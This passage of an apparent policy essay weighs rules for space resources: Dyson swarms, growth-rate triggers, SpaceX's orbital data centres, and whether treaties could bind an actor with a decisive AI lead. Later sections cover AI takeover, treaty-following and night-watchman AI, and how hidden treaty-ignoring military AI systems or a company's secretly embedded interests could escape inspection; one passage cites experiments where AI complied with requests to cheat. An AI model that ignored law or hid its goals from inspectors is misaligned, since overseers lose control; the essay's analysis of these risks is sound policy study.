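A one-year lead would make a builder's swarm about 2.8 times as large as a rival's if swarms double every eight months, and about 4,000 times as large if they double every month. Stone adds that the rival might not be able to accept second place, because one builder can put collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. Builders would then compete for ever closer orbits until their equipment could no longer shed the heat.

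#### Checking the 0.1% claim

Stone writes that even 0.1% of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, and would put the builder at least 80% of the way to a full one. The second claim is correct if progress is measured in doublings, because growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, and the swarm reaches 0.1% after about 45.

The first part looks too low if "Earth" means human energy production, which is about 1.7 × 10^13 watts:

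0.001 × 3.8 × 10^26 W ÷ 1.7 × 10^13 W ≈ 22 billion

If a third of the light is usable, as in the Mercury model, the ratio is still over seven billion. Stone's figure would be right only if the collectors turned about 3% of the light into useful energy. If "Earth" means all the sunlight that reaches the planet, the ratio is only about two million. Under any of these assumptions, a thousandth of a swarm would have far more energy than everyone on Earth.

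#### Whether Earth would decide it first

Commenters on the post raised two main objections, both about growth on Earth. One is that anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, so every power with the technology would be racing to grow at home, and none would wait a year while a rival got started. The other is that there may be so much room for growth on Earth that somebody would get a decisive strategic advantage without going to space.

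Human energy production is about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth, so it could double about 13 times before matching it. One country could gain a very large lead during those doublings. Capturing all of the Sun's output would allow about 31 more, but they would come later, when the competition between countries may already be decided.

Stone replies that a weaker country could shift its effort from Earth to space and overtake the leader there, since no economy on Earth could compete with a swarm. But Stone accepts that a superintelligence on Earth might beat someone with a swarm and a weaker AI, and that the second stage may not matter much.

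The critics' argument seems stronger. A country that is behind on Earth will usually be behind in rockets and robots too, so limits on a swarm would matter most if several powers were still roughly equal after a boom on Earth. That outcome is far from certain, but it is likely enough to justify a limit that takes nothing from anyone today.

The other objection is that the technology is a very long way off. One commenter likens the gap between today's small, separate, poorly funded projects and a self-copying factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. Closing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could run in secret. This is a fair description of the present but a weaker forecast, because AI could do much of the missing research. Even with AI's help, though, nobody could keep such a programme secret.

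### Whether anyone would notice

Stone thinks somebody might be able to hide the early stages of a swarm, for several reasons:

- The builder could pass as an asteroid mining company for years, since miners need solar power too.
- Collectors only millimetres thick would be almost invisible if they stayed edge-on to Earth. Astronomers already struggle to find asteroids hundreds of metres wide.
- The builder could work on the far side of the Sun, where the glare blocks the view from Earth.

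Stone is only about 20% sure that this would work, and doubts that it would work for long.

Even 20% may be too high if a government was trying to look. A flat collector that faces the Sun is edge-on to Earth only when the Sun and Earth are at right angles as seen from the collector. As it orbits, it will soon show more of its surface unless it turns away from the Sun and loses power. A spacecraft elsewhere in solar orbit can photograph the far side of the Sun, which is hidden from Earth, as NASA's two STEREO probes did in 2011.

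Heat is even harder to hide, because collectors and the machines they power turn nearly all the sunlight they use into heat, which they must radiate as infrared light. An array that caught as much sunlight as Earth does would glow about as brightly as a planet. A builder starting with one square kilometre of collectors near Mercury would reach that point after about 24 doublings and need 31 more to complete the swarm. That would leave other countries about 20 years if each doubling took eight months, or less than three years if each took one month.

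The collectors would probably be easy to see, but their purpose would be much harder to establish. A thousand square kilometres of panels around an asteroid could power a mine, a swarm, or a mine that later became a swarm. As with probes, a rule should therefore depend on something inspectors can measure, not on the owner's purpose.

### One eighth of the solar system

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that humanity use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable material while the economy keeps growing exponentially. The limit applies to mass and area, and covers planets, moons, comets and asteroids, but not the Sun.

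*Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) finds that the many proposals to treat space as wilderness usually borrow from precedents on Earth, such as the American Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty, and try to keep other worlds as untouched as possible. Elvis and Milligan also borrow from the Wilderness Act, but their main concern is that later generations will run out of material.

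Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth because an economy using that much is three doublings from using everything. It will use a quarter after one doubling time, half after two, and all after three. People are bad at noticing exponential growth until it is nearly over, so Elvis and Milligan want a warning while there is still time to stop. They rejected a sixteenth or a thirty-second because small errors in the growth rate would make warnings that early unreliable.

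The limit would leave plenty to use. By their estimate, an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves, or about half a million times if miners leave the four largest asteroids alone. That would be enough to build two million rings of iron girders, each as long as Earth's orbit. If space mining grew by 3.5% a year, roughly the rate at which iron production on Earth has grown since 1800, it would reach the tripwire in about 400 years.

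Finding more material wouldn't help for long. The Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but at 3.5% growth that would delay running out by only about 60 years. The far more distant Oort cloud of comets would add another 80 years.

The limit applies to the solar system as a whole, so people could mine some places heavily if they left others alone. Elvis and Milligan would measure use by surface area on planets and large moons, and by mass on most asteroids. If miners used a quarter of one group of asteroids and none of another group of the same size, the two together would be exactly at the limit. Officials could also double-count material from special places, such as the dwarf planet Ceres, to encourage miners to go elsewhere. Miners would lobby for whichever measure let them take the most. Elvis and Milligan accept this lobbying because they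 think the alternative is a central authority that would have too much power and be too far away to work.

The proposal would do little about an unfair first division, since it doesn't limit who gets the eighth. A single company could take all of it and still obey the rule.

#### What this means for triggers

At 3.5% annual growth, use of the material would double every 20 years, so the three remaining doublings would give people 60 years to change course. If space industry doubled every 18 months, they would have four and a half years. The amount of warning given by MacAskill's 1% threshold also depends on the doubling time.

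An if-then trigger should therefore start from the time governments need. If they want a certain number of years of warning, the trigger has to go off when the share in use reaches

2^(−warning time ÷ doubling time)

The last column of the table uses 20 years of warning. That isn't excessive, since governments took 28 years from the first enquiries about Antarctic minerals to bring a mining ban into force.

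| Doubling time | Time left once an eighth is in use | Share in use 20 years before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 60 years | one half |
| 5 years | 15 years | one sixteenth |
| 18 months | 4.5 years | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 months | 2 years | about 1 in a billion |

No fixed percentage suits every growth rate in the table. A trigger of one in a billion would come far too early if industry doubled every 20 years, and a trigger of one eighth would come far too late if it doubled every eight months. Nobody knows in advance how fast industry will grow, so negotiators would do better to specify the warning time in the treaty and calculate the threshold from the growth that inspectors measure.

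### A million data centres in orbit

Companies have begun to plan large groups of solar collectors, though around Earth and for a different purpose. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites' use of radio in the United States, for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company calling the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX explained the plan in more ordinary terms, saying that demand for AI computing is surging and that orbit offers plenty of sunlight and an easy way to shed heat.

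The FCC approved SpaceX's orbital data center system, Starmind, on 25 November. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that nine companies plan such systems. Five are American and need the FCC's permission, but so far only SpaceX has it. Google is also working on computing in space through Project Suncatcher.

Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026) lists Amazon and Viasat among the opponents of the approval. The American Astronomical Society said the decision would undermine decades of public investment in telescopes. The Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, had asked for a review of the cumulative effects on the night sky and of how so many launches and satellites burning up would affect the atmosphere. The FCC answered that effects on astronomy and the environment are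 outside its jurisdiction.

The FCC did attach conditions about debris. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains that SpaceX may use two altitude bands below 600 km now, but must file a final debris plan before it uses the four higher ones. The FCC put off deciding on SpaceX's request for the option to send some dead satellites into orbit around the Sun. SpaceX must report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit and how often they had to avoid a collision. Separate rules that the FCC (2026) adopted in July require operators to share tracking data. These requirements are meant to prevent collisions, but inspectors could use similar reports to watch for a swarm.

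SpaceX had also asked to be excused from the usual deployment deadlines, but the licence sets them anyway. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. Like the ITU's milestones for low-orbit fleets, these deadlines discourage hoarding but reward whoever builds fastest.

#### How close this is to a swarm

Starmind would be an enormous fleet of satellites but a negligible part of a Dyson swarm. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Even if each were a solid square of solar panels 75 metres on a side, surely an overestimate, a million of them would catch less than 8 × 10^12 watts, or about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. The fleet would have to double in size more than 35 times to catch 0.1% of that output.

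Starmind's satellites also lack the feedback loop, because people would build them on Earth and launch them on rockets, so a satellite in orbit doesn't speed up the next one. The change to watch for is a factory in space that makes collectors from local material and powers itself with the collectors it has already made. Once such a factory exists, 35 doublings could take about 23 years at the pace of the Mercury model.

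#### What the law says about sunlight

Stone writes that it is currently legal to seize power with a Dyson swarm. This looks right for collecting sunlight, since no treaty limits how much anyone may collect. NASA's Parker Solar Probe runs on sunlight in orbit around the Sun, and nobody has objected. A company could argue that its swarm does the same thing on a larger scale. It could rely on the 2015 American law for the mining, although other countries dispute that law.

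The best argument against capturing most of the Sun's energy is that the Outer Space Treaty bans appropriating outer space itself, as well as the Moon and planets, "by means of use". A few collectors take nothing from anyone, because sunlight that misses Earth would otherwise go unused. But a builder who catches most of the light in the best orbits leaves little for later arrivals, and collectors that shade someone else's clearly exclude that person. The treaty also requires a country to consult others before doing anything that could interfere harmfully with their activities in space. Neither rule sets a threshold, so a court would have very little guidance.

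Regulators would also have fewer opportunities to refuse permission. The FCC was involved with Starmind because its satellites, which communicate mainly by laser, need a backup radio link. Collectors made from asteroid metal wouldn't need a launch licence, and if they communicated only by laser, they might not need a radio licence either. The treaty would still require the builder's government to authorise and supervise the work, but few governments have a procedure for this, and the government might itself be the builder.

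### Limits by mass, power or growth

A limit on mass is the most familiar kind and the only one of the three that protects planets and asteroids for their own sake. It is poor protection against a swarm because collectors can be very thin. If a builder took an eighth of the asteroid belt, as Elvis and Milligan would allow, and turned half of that into iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, the film could catch about 45% of the Sun's output, ignoring the struts. One asteroid about 75 km wide could supply enough film to catch 0.1%, which would be enough to dwarf every economy on Earth. A mass limit low enough to prevent this would also stop people from building large habitats, which need thick walls against radiation and threaten nobody.

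A limit on captured power would address the real danger directly. It would apply equally to collectors made from Mercury, asteroids or the Moon, and inspectors could check compliance by measuring heat. If a treaty let each country and its companies capture up to 1.7 × 10^13 watts in space, about as much power as humanity now produces, all of Starmind would fit well under the limit. A country that broke the limit would still need about 34 doublings to reach 0.1% of the Sun's output. Other countries would have roughly 23 years to respond if its industry doubled every eight months, but less than three years if it doubled every month.

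A power ceiling wouldn't protect any particular place, so governments would still need something like the proposed cap on how much anyone may take from one asteroid. They would also have to count both solar panels and mirrors that focus sunlight on a furnace toward the ceiling, or builders would switch to mirrors.

A limit on growth would be awkward in practice, even though fast growth is what leaves so little time to react. A company with one satellite doubles its capacity by launching a second, so the rule would have to exempt small operators, and a large operator could then split itself into many small ones. A growth limit would also protect whoever was already ahead. If one country has ten times the capacity of another and neither may double more than once every five years, the leader can stay ten times ahead indefinitely. Under a power ceiling, the second country could catch up.

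Growth rates are more useful for setting a trigger. A treaty could require countries to begin talks as soon as any builder was on course to capture 0.1% of the Sun's output within 15 years. If the builder's capacity doubled every 18 months, talks would start when it captured about 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. With an eight-month doubling time, they would start at about 40% of that sunlight. With a two-month doubling time, the threshold would be less than a thousandth of a watt, so talks would have to start before anyone built the first collector. Growth might be that fast, so governments can't count on a trigger to give them enough time. It would be safer to put a power ceiling into force now, while the ceiling is thousands of times the power of anything in orbit.

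## Whether the rules could bind an actor with a decisive lead in AI

A power ceiling, a ban on probes or a cap on mining would be most useful against a country far ahead of the others, which is also the country that could most easily ignore it.

A government keeps to an international rule if others would detect a violation, if they would punish it, if it would gain too little by cheating, or if it doesn't want to cheat. Roughly, it will break the rule when

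*G* > *d* × *P* + *V*

Here *G* is what the actor would gain by breaking the rule, *d* is the chance that others find out in time to respond, *P* is how much their response would harm it, and *V* is how much it minds breaking the rule.

Suppose an illegal asteroid mine would earn $10 billion, with a 90% chance of detection followed by sanctions costing $50 billion. The expected penalty is $45 billion, so even a government with no scruples would leave the asteroid alone. Sanctions would hardly matter to a country with a decisive strategic advantage if it needed nothing from the countries imposing them. Those countries might still see what it was doing, since a large build-up in space is hard to hide, but they couldn't stop it. The gain would also be far larger, because the leader could take most of the Sun's output instead of one asteroid, so *V* would be the only remaining restraint.

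### How a country could get that far ahead without a war

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the leader in AI could come to dominate without attacking anyone. He describes the essay as speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times as large. After AGI, however, a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, so larger economies might grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with a simple equation:

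*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace of growth. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts out twice as large as another. In the model, the larger country's output eventually becomes infinite, which can't happen in reality, but its lead grows well before then. Halfway to the date when its output becomes infinite, it is three times as large as its rival. Nine-tenths of the way there, it is 11 times as large, and at 99% it is 101 times as large.

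Trade complicates this. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. (A literal eightfold rise from a quarter would be 200%. The comparison works if it applies to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of the total.)

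No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. Cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Davidson thinks a country might accept that loss if its economy would soon be doubling every year, or that it could withdraw from trade gradually.

Davidson considers the copying of technology a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block such sales. Davidson thinks such a block is most likely if a small group seizes power, or if the United States and its allies deliberately try to outgrow authoritarian countries.

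A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know anything worth leaking. The commenter argues that even a small country with a head start of months or years could then outgrow the world, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The claim about secrecy is plausible for the design of an AI system but less convincing for robots, since a foreign buyer can take one apart.

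Space resources matter in Davidson's argument mainly because they could make a lead last. Suppose the United States reached 90% of world output through better technology. Once it had little left to discover, other countries could catch up. But if it had used its lead to take 90% of the solar system, they would lack the resources to do so. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of space.

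Interim restraint would be valuable even if it did not prevent a lead, because it could keep the lead temporary. But the leader would have to comply throughout the period when nobody could force it to.

### Promises made while the winner is unknown

The obvious remedy is to get promises early. In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill imagines the United States committing to share power and benefits with China and to respect its sovereignty. In return, China would let the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone. Each side could monitor the other by tracking computer chips and AI researchers. MacAskill thinks such a deal would serve American interests, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

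The average amount of pie is the same in both cases, so the argument depends on what the leader wants the pie for. In the table, the whole pie has a value of 1.

| How the leader values resources | A certain 80% | An 80% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra unit matters less (square root) | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Every unit matters equally | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each extra unit matters more (square) | 0.64 | 0.80 |
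| Only total control counts | 0 | 0.80 |

MacAskill is right about people who want resources for a good life, since a tiny fraction of the solar system would give them nearly everything they could use. His argument fails for a leader who wants as much as possible of something, such as happy people or monuments. Such a leader would be indifferent between sharing and racing, so any small disadvantage of sharing would make racing the better choice. The argument also fails for a government that cares about supremacy itself, or one that thinks a rival with any territory is almost as bad as a rival with everything.

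Whether a leader would accept a deal also depends on its chance of winning. A leader with the square-root preferences would refuse an 80% share if it thought its chance was 95%. On Moorhouse's assumption that only orders of magnitude count, it would hold out for more than 80% once its chance passed about 97.6%. After it has won, giving away a fifth is a pure loss if its preferences are selfish, so it would have a reason to break a promise that was attractive when it was made.

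Other countries can foresee this. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that countries lagging in AI may fear that a leader will break its promises as the gap grows. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning and the leader offers it 20% of space. If the country thinks the leader is 70% likely to keep its word, the offer is worth only 14% of space on average. A cautious government might still accept, because it would otherwise have an 80% chance of getting nothing. If it valued a share of space in proportion to the square root of the share's size, it would accept if it thought the leader was at least 45% likely to keep its word.

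MacAskill also hopes that repetition will help. The United States could pledge to build only so many power stations a year and keep to that, and China could do the same, with each watching the other before renewing its pledge. This is the standard solution to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat. Suppose cooperation earns each side 3 a year, cheating earns 5 once, and both earn 1 a year after that. Cooperating is then worthwhile if next year counts at least half as much as this year:

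(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

If cheating once could bring in 1,000, next year would have to count for 99.8% as much as this year for repeated pledges to hold. A chance of taking the solar system is a prize of that kind. Repeated pledges therefore work better early in an industrial boom, when a year's cheating gains little, than when one actor could win outright.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States once offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Inspectors wouldn't have to judge what a national plant of this kind was for, because having one would be a violation.

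Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman had chosen to negotiate, presented a tougher version to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

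Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then discuss control. He also refused to give up the veto. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

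Historians still argue about how sincere the offer was, but the order of the steps would have been a serious problem anyway. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and abandon its programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would still have known how to make more after destroying them. Stalin also had less to gain from a deal than Washington supposed, because his spies had supplied details of the American design and he had ordered a crash programme in 1945.

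The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is some evidence that a leader may offer to accept limits. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and many of its scientists expected the Soviet Union to catch up within several years. It was offering to give up an advantage it would probably lose anyway. An AI leader that could make its advantage permanent would not have that reason to accept limits.

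However, a country with no hope of catching up in AI might accept terms that Stalin refused. A similar offer would have the best chance when the leader fears losing its lead and the others fear they will never catch up. Both fears are reasonable while nobody knows how fast AI will improve, but they can't both last long once people find out.

### Sharing power inside the leading country or alliance

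A leader in AI is usually more than one person, so if several institutions had to agree before a country could claim space resources, any of them could block the claim. MacAskill wants any single country that leads in AI to spread power across several companies and to have strong protections against a takeover. He also considers a coalition of democracies with power balanced between them, or a project that includes the whole world.

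Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, and factories take years to build, so MacAskill expects these countries to have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They could ask the leader to accept a binding limit on space claims in return for what they supply. They would have to ask early, because the leader could use its AI to build suppliers of its own.

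Internal checks also depend on people whom AI could replace. An official today can resign, leak a document or refuse an order. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, an AI agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to the law would do none of these things, and nobody could threaten its career or bank account because it would have neither. The article cites experiments in which machines were far more likely than humans to comply when people asked them to cheat on their behalf. MacAskill's suggested protections include requiring AI systems to follow the law and buying military AI from several suppliers.

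However, checks of this kind mostly protect the coalition's members from each other. A legislature, five companies and three allies might all refuse to let any one of them take the solar system, then agree to divide it among themselves, which would leave billions of people outside the coalition no better off.

Davidson describes a reason for coalition members to hesitate before excluding others. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them trade only with each other until they have outgrown the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who expects to be excluded in a later split has reason to oppose the first one. Davidson isn't very persuaded by this, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The worry should be stronger in an alliance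 of independent countries, at least until they find a way to make promises that none of them can break.

### Treaties that AI systems enforce

AI might make such a promise possible. In Forethought's essay on lasting effects, MacAskill suggests that two countries could write a treaty and agree to give every military and law-enforcement AI in both countries the goal of upholding it. If a president ordered a violation, the AIs needed to carry it out would refuse. Compliance would then no longer depend on the president's wishes or on anyone's ability to punish the country.

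The AI-run institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could also uphold an agreement between countries, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A pause on space claims would not need to last nearly as long as they think such an institution could. MacAskill also notes that AI-enforced treaties need not be permanent.

*Treaty-Following AI* describes a version that leaves more control with governments. An agent would do what its government asked unless that meant breaching a particular treaty. Inspectors could then check how the agents were built instead of watching everything they did, so governments would have to reveal fewer secrets.

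Everything depends on whether a rival can verify the machines. MacAskill says this would be possible in principle once researchers can read an AI's goals from its internal workings. It would have to be every machine, or nearly so. Suppose a country has a million military AI systems, and 100 of them secretly ignore the treaty. Inspectors who examine 1,000 at random have about a 90% chance of missing all 100:

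(1 − 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000)^100 ≈ 0.90

They would also miss any system the country had failed to declare. Verification gets weaker as the lead grows, because a country that is far behind might not understand the leader's AI well enough to inspect it. Governments would need to install and check these systems while their countries' AI abilities were still fairly close, and keep checking every upgrade.

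Space raises two further problems. First, an agent that follows a treaty has to interpret it, and governments have disagreed for decades about whether mining counts as appropriation. If the drafters leave a word undefined, each country will want its agents to use its own interpretation. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests giving such treaties special rules of interpretation and a body to settle disputes, which would help only if the parties could agree on them. Second, the article covers only agents that governments use, but a treaty on space claims would also have to cover those of private companies, which would probably do most of the mining.

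Even so, this is the most promising way to keep a leader from breaking its commitments, because the leader binds itself before it wins. It requires real advances in verifying AI systems' goals before any actor gains a decisive lead.

### A night-watchman for Earth

The peacekeeping AI proposed in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would hold the decisive lead itself. A leading country or coalition would build it, and it would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism as well as premature claims to space. For example, if Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would tell Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy the weapons without hurting anyone.

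To keep its lead, the night-watchman would block or audit any AI that could rival it. It would also keep improving itself, so that other countries could have more capable AI over time without becoming a threat. It might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy.

To create the AI, the major powers would first negotiate a document setting out its duties. They would then monitor its training closely enough to be sure that it followed the document and that nobody had built in a back door. Once running, the AI could also ensure that no interstellar probe left without the supervisor that Forethought wants aboard.

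The post assumes that engineers already know how to make AI systems trustworthy. That is a large assumption, but any plan for using superintelligence safely has to make it. Politically, a country that was ahead would have to hand a neutral AI an advantage it could have kept, so the plan probably has to begin while the leader still fears a war or a rival's late surge. The powers might also demand exceptions. The author reluctantly accepts that China might insist on one for Taiwan, and a country with a strong space programme could ask for one covering the asteroids.

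If the powers couldn't trust a single system, the post suggests that a Chinese night-watchman might oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. But the two systems could disagree about whether a launch was allowed, and if one was much stronger, the arrangement would again depend on the goodwill of the country that built the stronger one.

One commenter doubts that the obstacle has been a lack of technology. Countries could already make very strong commitments, for instance by threatening nuclear retaliation against anyone who broke a rule, but they rarely know what they want to commit to. They could also find human judges with little stake in a dispute, but powerful countries have seldom deferred to such judges. The commenter sees more promise in an impartial enforcer that won't abuse its surveillance for other purposes. That seems right, and if so,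 a night-watchman would help most with rules that countries already accept.

#### What happens if the talks fail

The commenter who pointed out that space has no natural starting point for negotiations also explains why a starting point matters. Countries bargain today knowing that war is the last resort. If the night-watchman forbids war, every bargain will depend on what happens instead when talks fail.

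Suppose space is worth a total of 100 to two countries if they agree on how to use it, and they split the gain from agreeing equally. Each country then gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus half of what remains of the 100 after both countries' no-agreement amounts are subtracted.

| Fallback if talks fail | Leader's fallback | Laggard's fallback | Leader gets in a deal | Laggard gets in a deal |
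|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use anything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Whoever arrives first keeps it | 70 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Equal shares per person, with three times as many people in the lagging country | 20 | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The choice of fallback nearly determines the division. Interim restraint corresponds to the first row. A pause that lasts until everyone agrees moves 30 points from the leader to the laggard compared with a race, although its supporters present it as a way of leaving the question open, and a leader that understood this would object to the pause.

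A deal may still be possible if the night-watchman offers the leader enough in other ways. If the leader valued avoiding a war at more than 20, it would be better off with peace and half of space than with a race that brought it 70. The negotiators could also agree on a fallback between the first two rows. Either way, they would be bargaining over shares at the outset.

### One company's rockets

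A government can keep a promise about space only if it controls the companies that fly there. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a University of Cambridge working paper, found that SpaceX's share of all mass launched into orbit rose from under 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025. Its share of the mass on American launches was 94%.

The figure of 80% somewhat overstates how much others depend on SpaceX, because 72% of the company's launches in 2025 carried its own Starlink satellites. If launches are a fair guide to mass, SpaceX carried about 53% of everything else:

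(0.28 × 80) ÷ (0.28 × 80 + 20) ≈ 0.53

That is still a dominant position, and Marcuzzi and Terzi expect it to strengthen because frequent launches make reusable rockets cheaper, which makes Starlink profitable, and Starlink's profits pay for more rockets. They cite an estimate that SpaceX is about ten years ahead of its competitors. Semafor reported in June 2026 that the company's stock market listing had valued it at over $2 trillion, and that China had not yet developed a reusable rocket. Other American rockets may not be much of a backup. Novelly (2026), in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*, linked an accident involving a competitor's rocket to a wider launch shortage, at a time when companies and the military need several reliable ways to reach orbit.

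In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts during a quarrel with Elon Musk. Musk responded by threatening to retire the Dragon capsule, the only American craft then carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours, but if he had carried it out, the government would have had no quick replacement.

Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX with the English East India Company, which Britain left largely unregulated for a long time because it feared losing ground to the Dutch and the French. A 1693 inquiry found that the company was bribing members of Parliament. Parliament gave the company a government-appointed governor-general in 1773, but the state didn't take over its territories until 1858, after famines and financial crises. The parallel has limits, as Marcuzzi and Terzi accept. Nobody lives on the Moon for a company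 to conquer or tax, and a modern government can refuse a launch licence, which is much easier than controlling an army in Bengal.

Because rivalry with China discourages the US government from holding SpaceX back, Marcuzzi and Terzi recommend measures that would reduce the government's dependence on the company without weakening it. The government could keep a second launch provider in business, attach conditions to its contracts with SpaceX, appoint a director to the company's board or buy a minority stake. One contract condition could be a pause on large claims. SpaceX might well accept that now, while it cannot make such claims and needs the government's business.

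Dependence on one company also makes enforcement easier for a government willing to enforce the rules, because whoever controls nearly all launches can stop almost anyone else from sending machines into space. The United States could have around 99% of launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in service, according to a podcast summary in Forethought's *ForeWord*, which also raises the possibility that the country could then "pull up the ladder" behind it. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them.

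The other 1% couldn't restrain the United States by competing, but other countries could jam or hack its spacecraft, blind them with lasers from the ground, or strike its launch sites. Such attacks would be extremely dangerous, but because they are possible, the leader's expected penalty isn't yet zero. It would fall sharply once factories in space could grow without supplies from Earth. Filling low orbits with debris to trap everyone else on the ground looks like a poor strategy. *Could space debris block access to outer space?* points out that an attacker could launch only so much before someone stopped it, and that rockets could carry better shielding. The post doesn't rule out that armed forces have better ways to block launches.

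A company might itself become the leader, which Davidson thinks is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to own more machinery than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. Starting with $1 trillion, the company would need nearly nine doublings. If its monopoly lasted nine months from that starting point, its machinery would have to double every month. Davidson first expected doubling to take about a year soon after AGI, which would be far too slow, but he now finds faster doubling more plausible. A treaty between governments would not bind such a company unless some government could still make it obey.

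### Whether anyone's property would survive

All of these arrangements assume that people remain in charge. The post *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights are entries in government databases and last only as long as someone powerful defends them. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold, but that did not stop the Spanish from taking it. A superintelligence that wanted the universe would have no more reason to respect a human's deed to a galaxy. Even if it did respect contracts, it could talk people into signing their property away. Several AI systems might honour each other's claims, but that wouldn't help humans, who would not be part of the agreement.

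Scott Alexander agrees in the comments that if AI has harmful goals of its own, nobody gets anything. But he thinks companies might succeed in building AI that follows published rules, including obeying the law and serving its users. Money and property could then survive, because the people in charge would mostly be rich and attached to the existing order, and events would move too fast for anyone to replace it. Another commenter answers that a whole company, and not only its chief executive, might betray everyone else by quietly agreeing to put its own interests into the AI.

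The sceptics have a good case against buying AI shares today in the hope of owning galaxies, but their argument is weaker against interim restraint. If AI takes over, a pause and a property claim will be equally worthless, and making AI trustworthy matters more than either. If AI obeys people, they can tell it to leave the asteroids alone without first agreeing on who owns them. However, a pause, like property, lasts only as long as someone powerful defends it.

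Other people fear that a bargain would last too long. If China received a share of space in return for cooperating on AI, and superintelligent machines enforced the deal, a dictator could rule that share forever. One critic of the *AI 2040* plan estimates that as many as 10^52 people might eventually live under such a government and finds this profoundly troubling, even if their lives were good on the whole.

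Leaving China out wouldn't remove this danger. If China had a 20% chance of winning a race, it would have a 20% chance of ruling everything, which on average equals ruling a fifth for certain. Which outcome is worse depends on whether free societies next to an autocracy would do some good, for example by taking in people who left. Negotiators could try to make that possible by attaching conditions to every share, such as a right to leave and a ban on torture, which the night-watchman would enforce. An autocrat would be more likely to accept these conditions for star systems not yet inhabited than for people they already rule.
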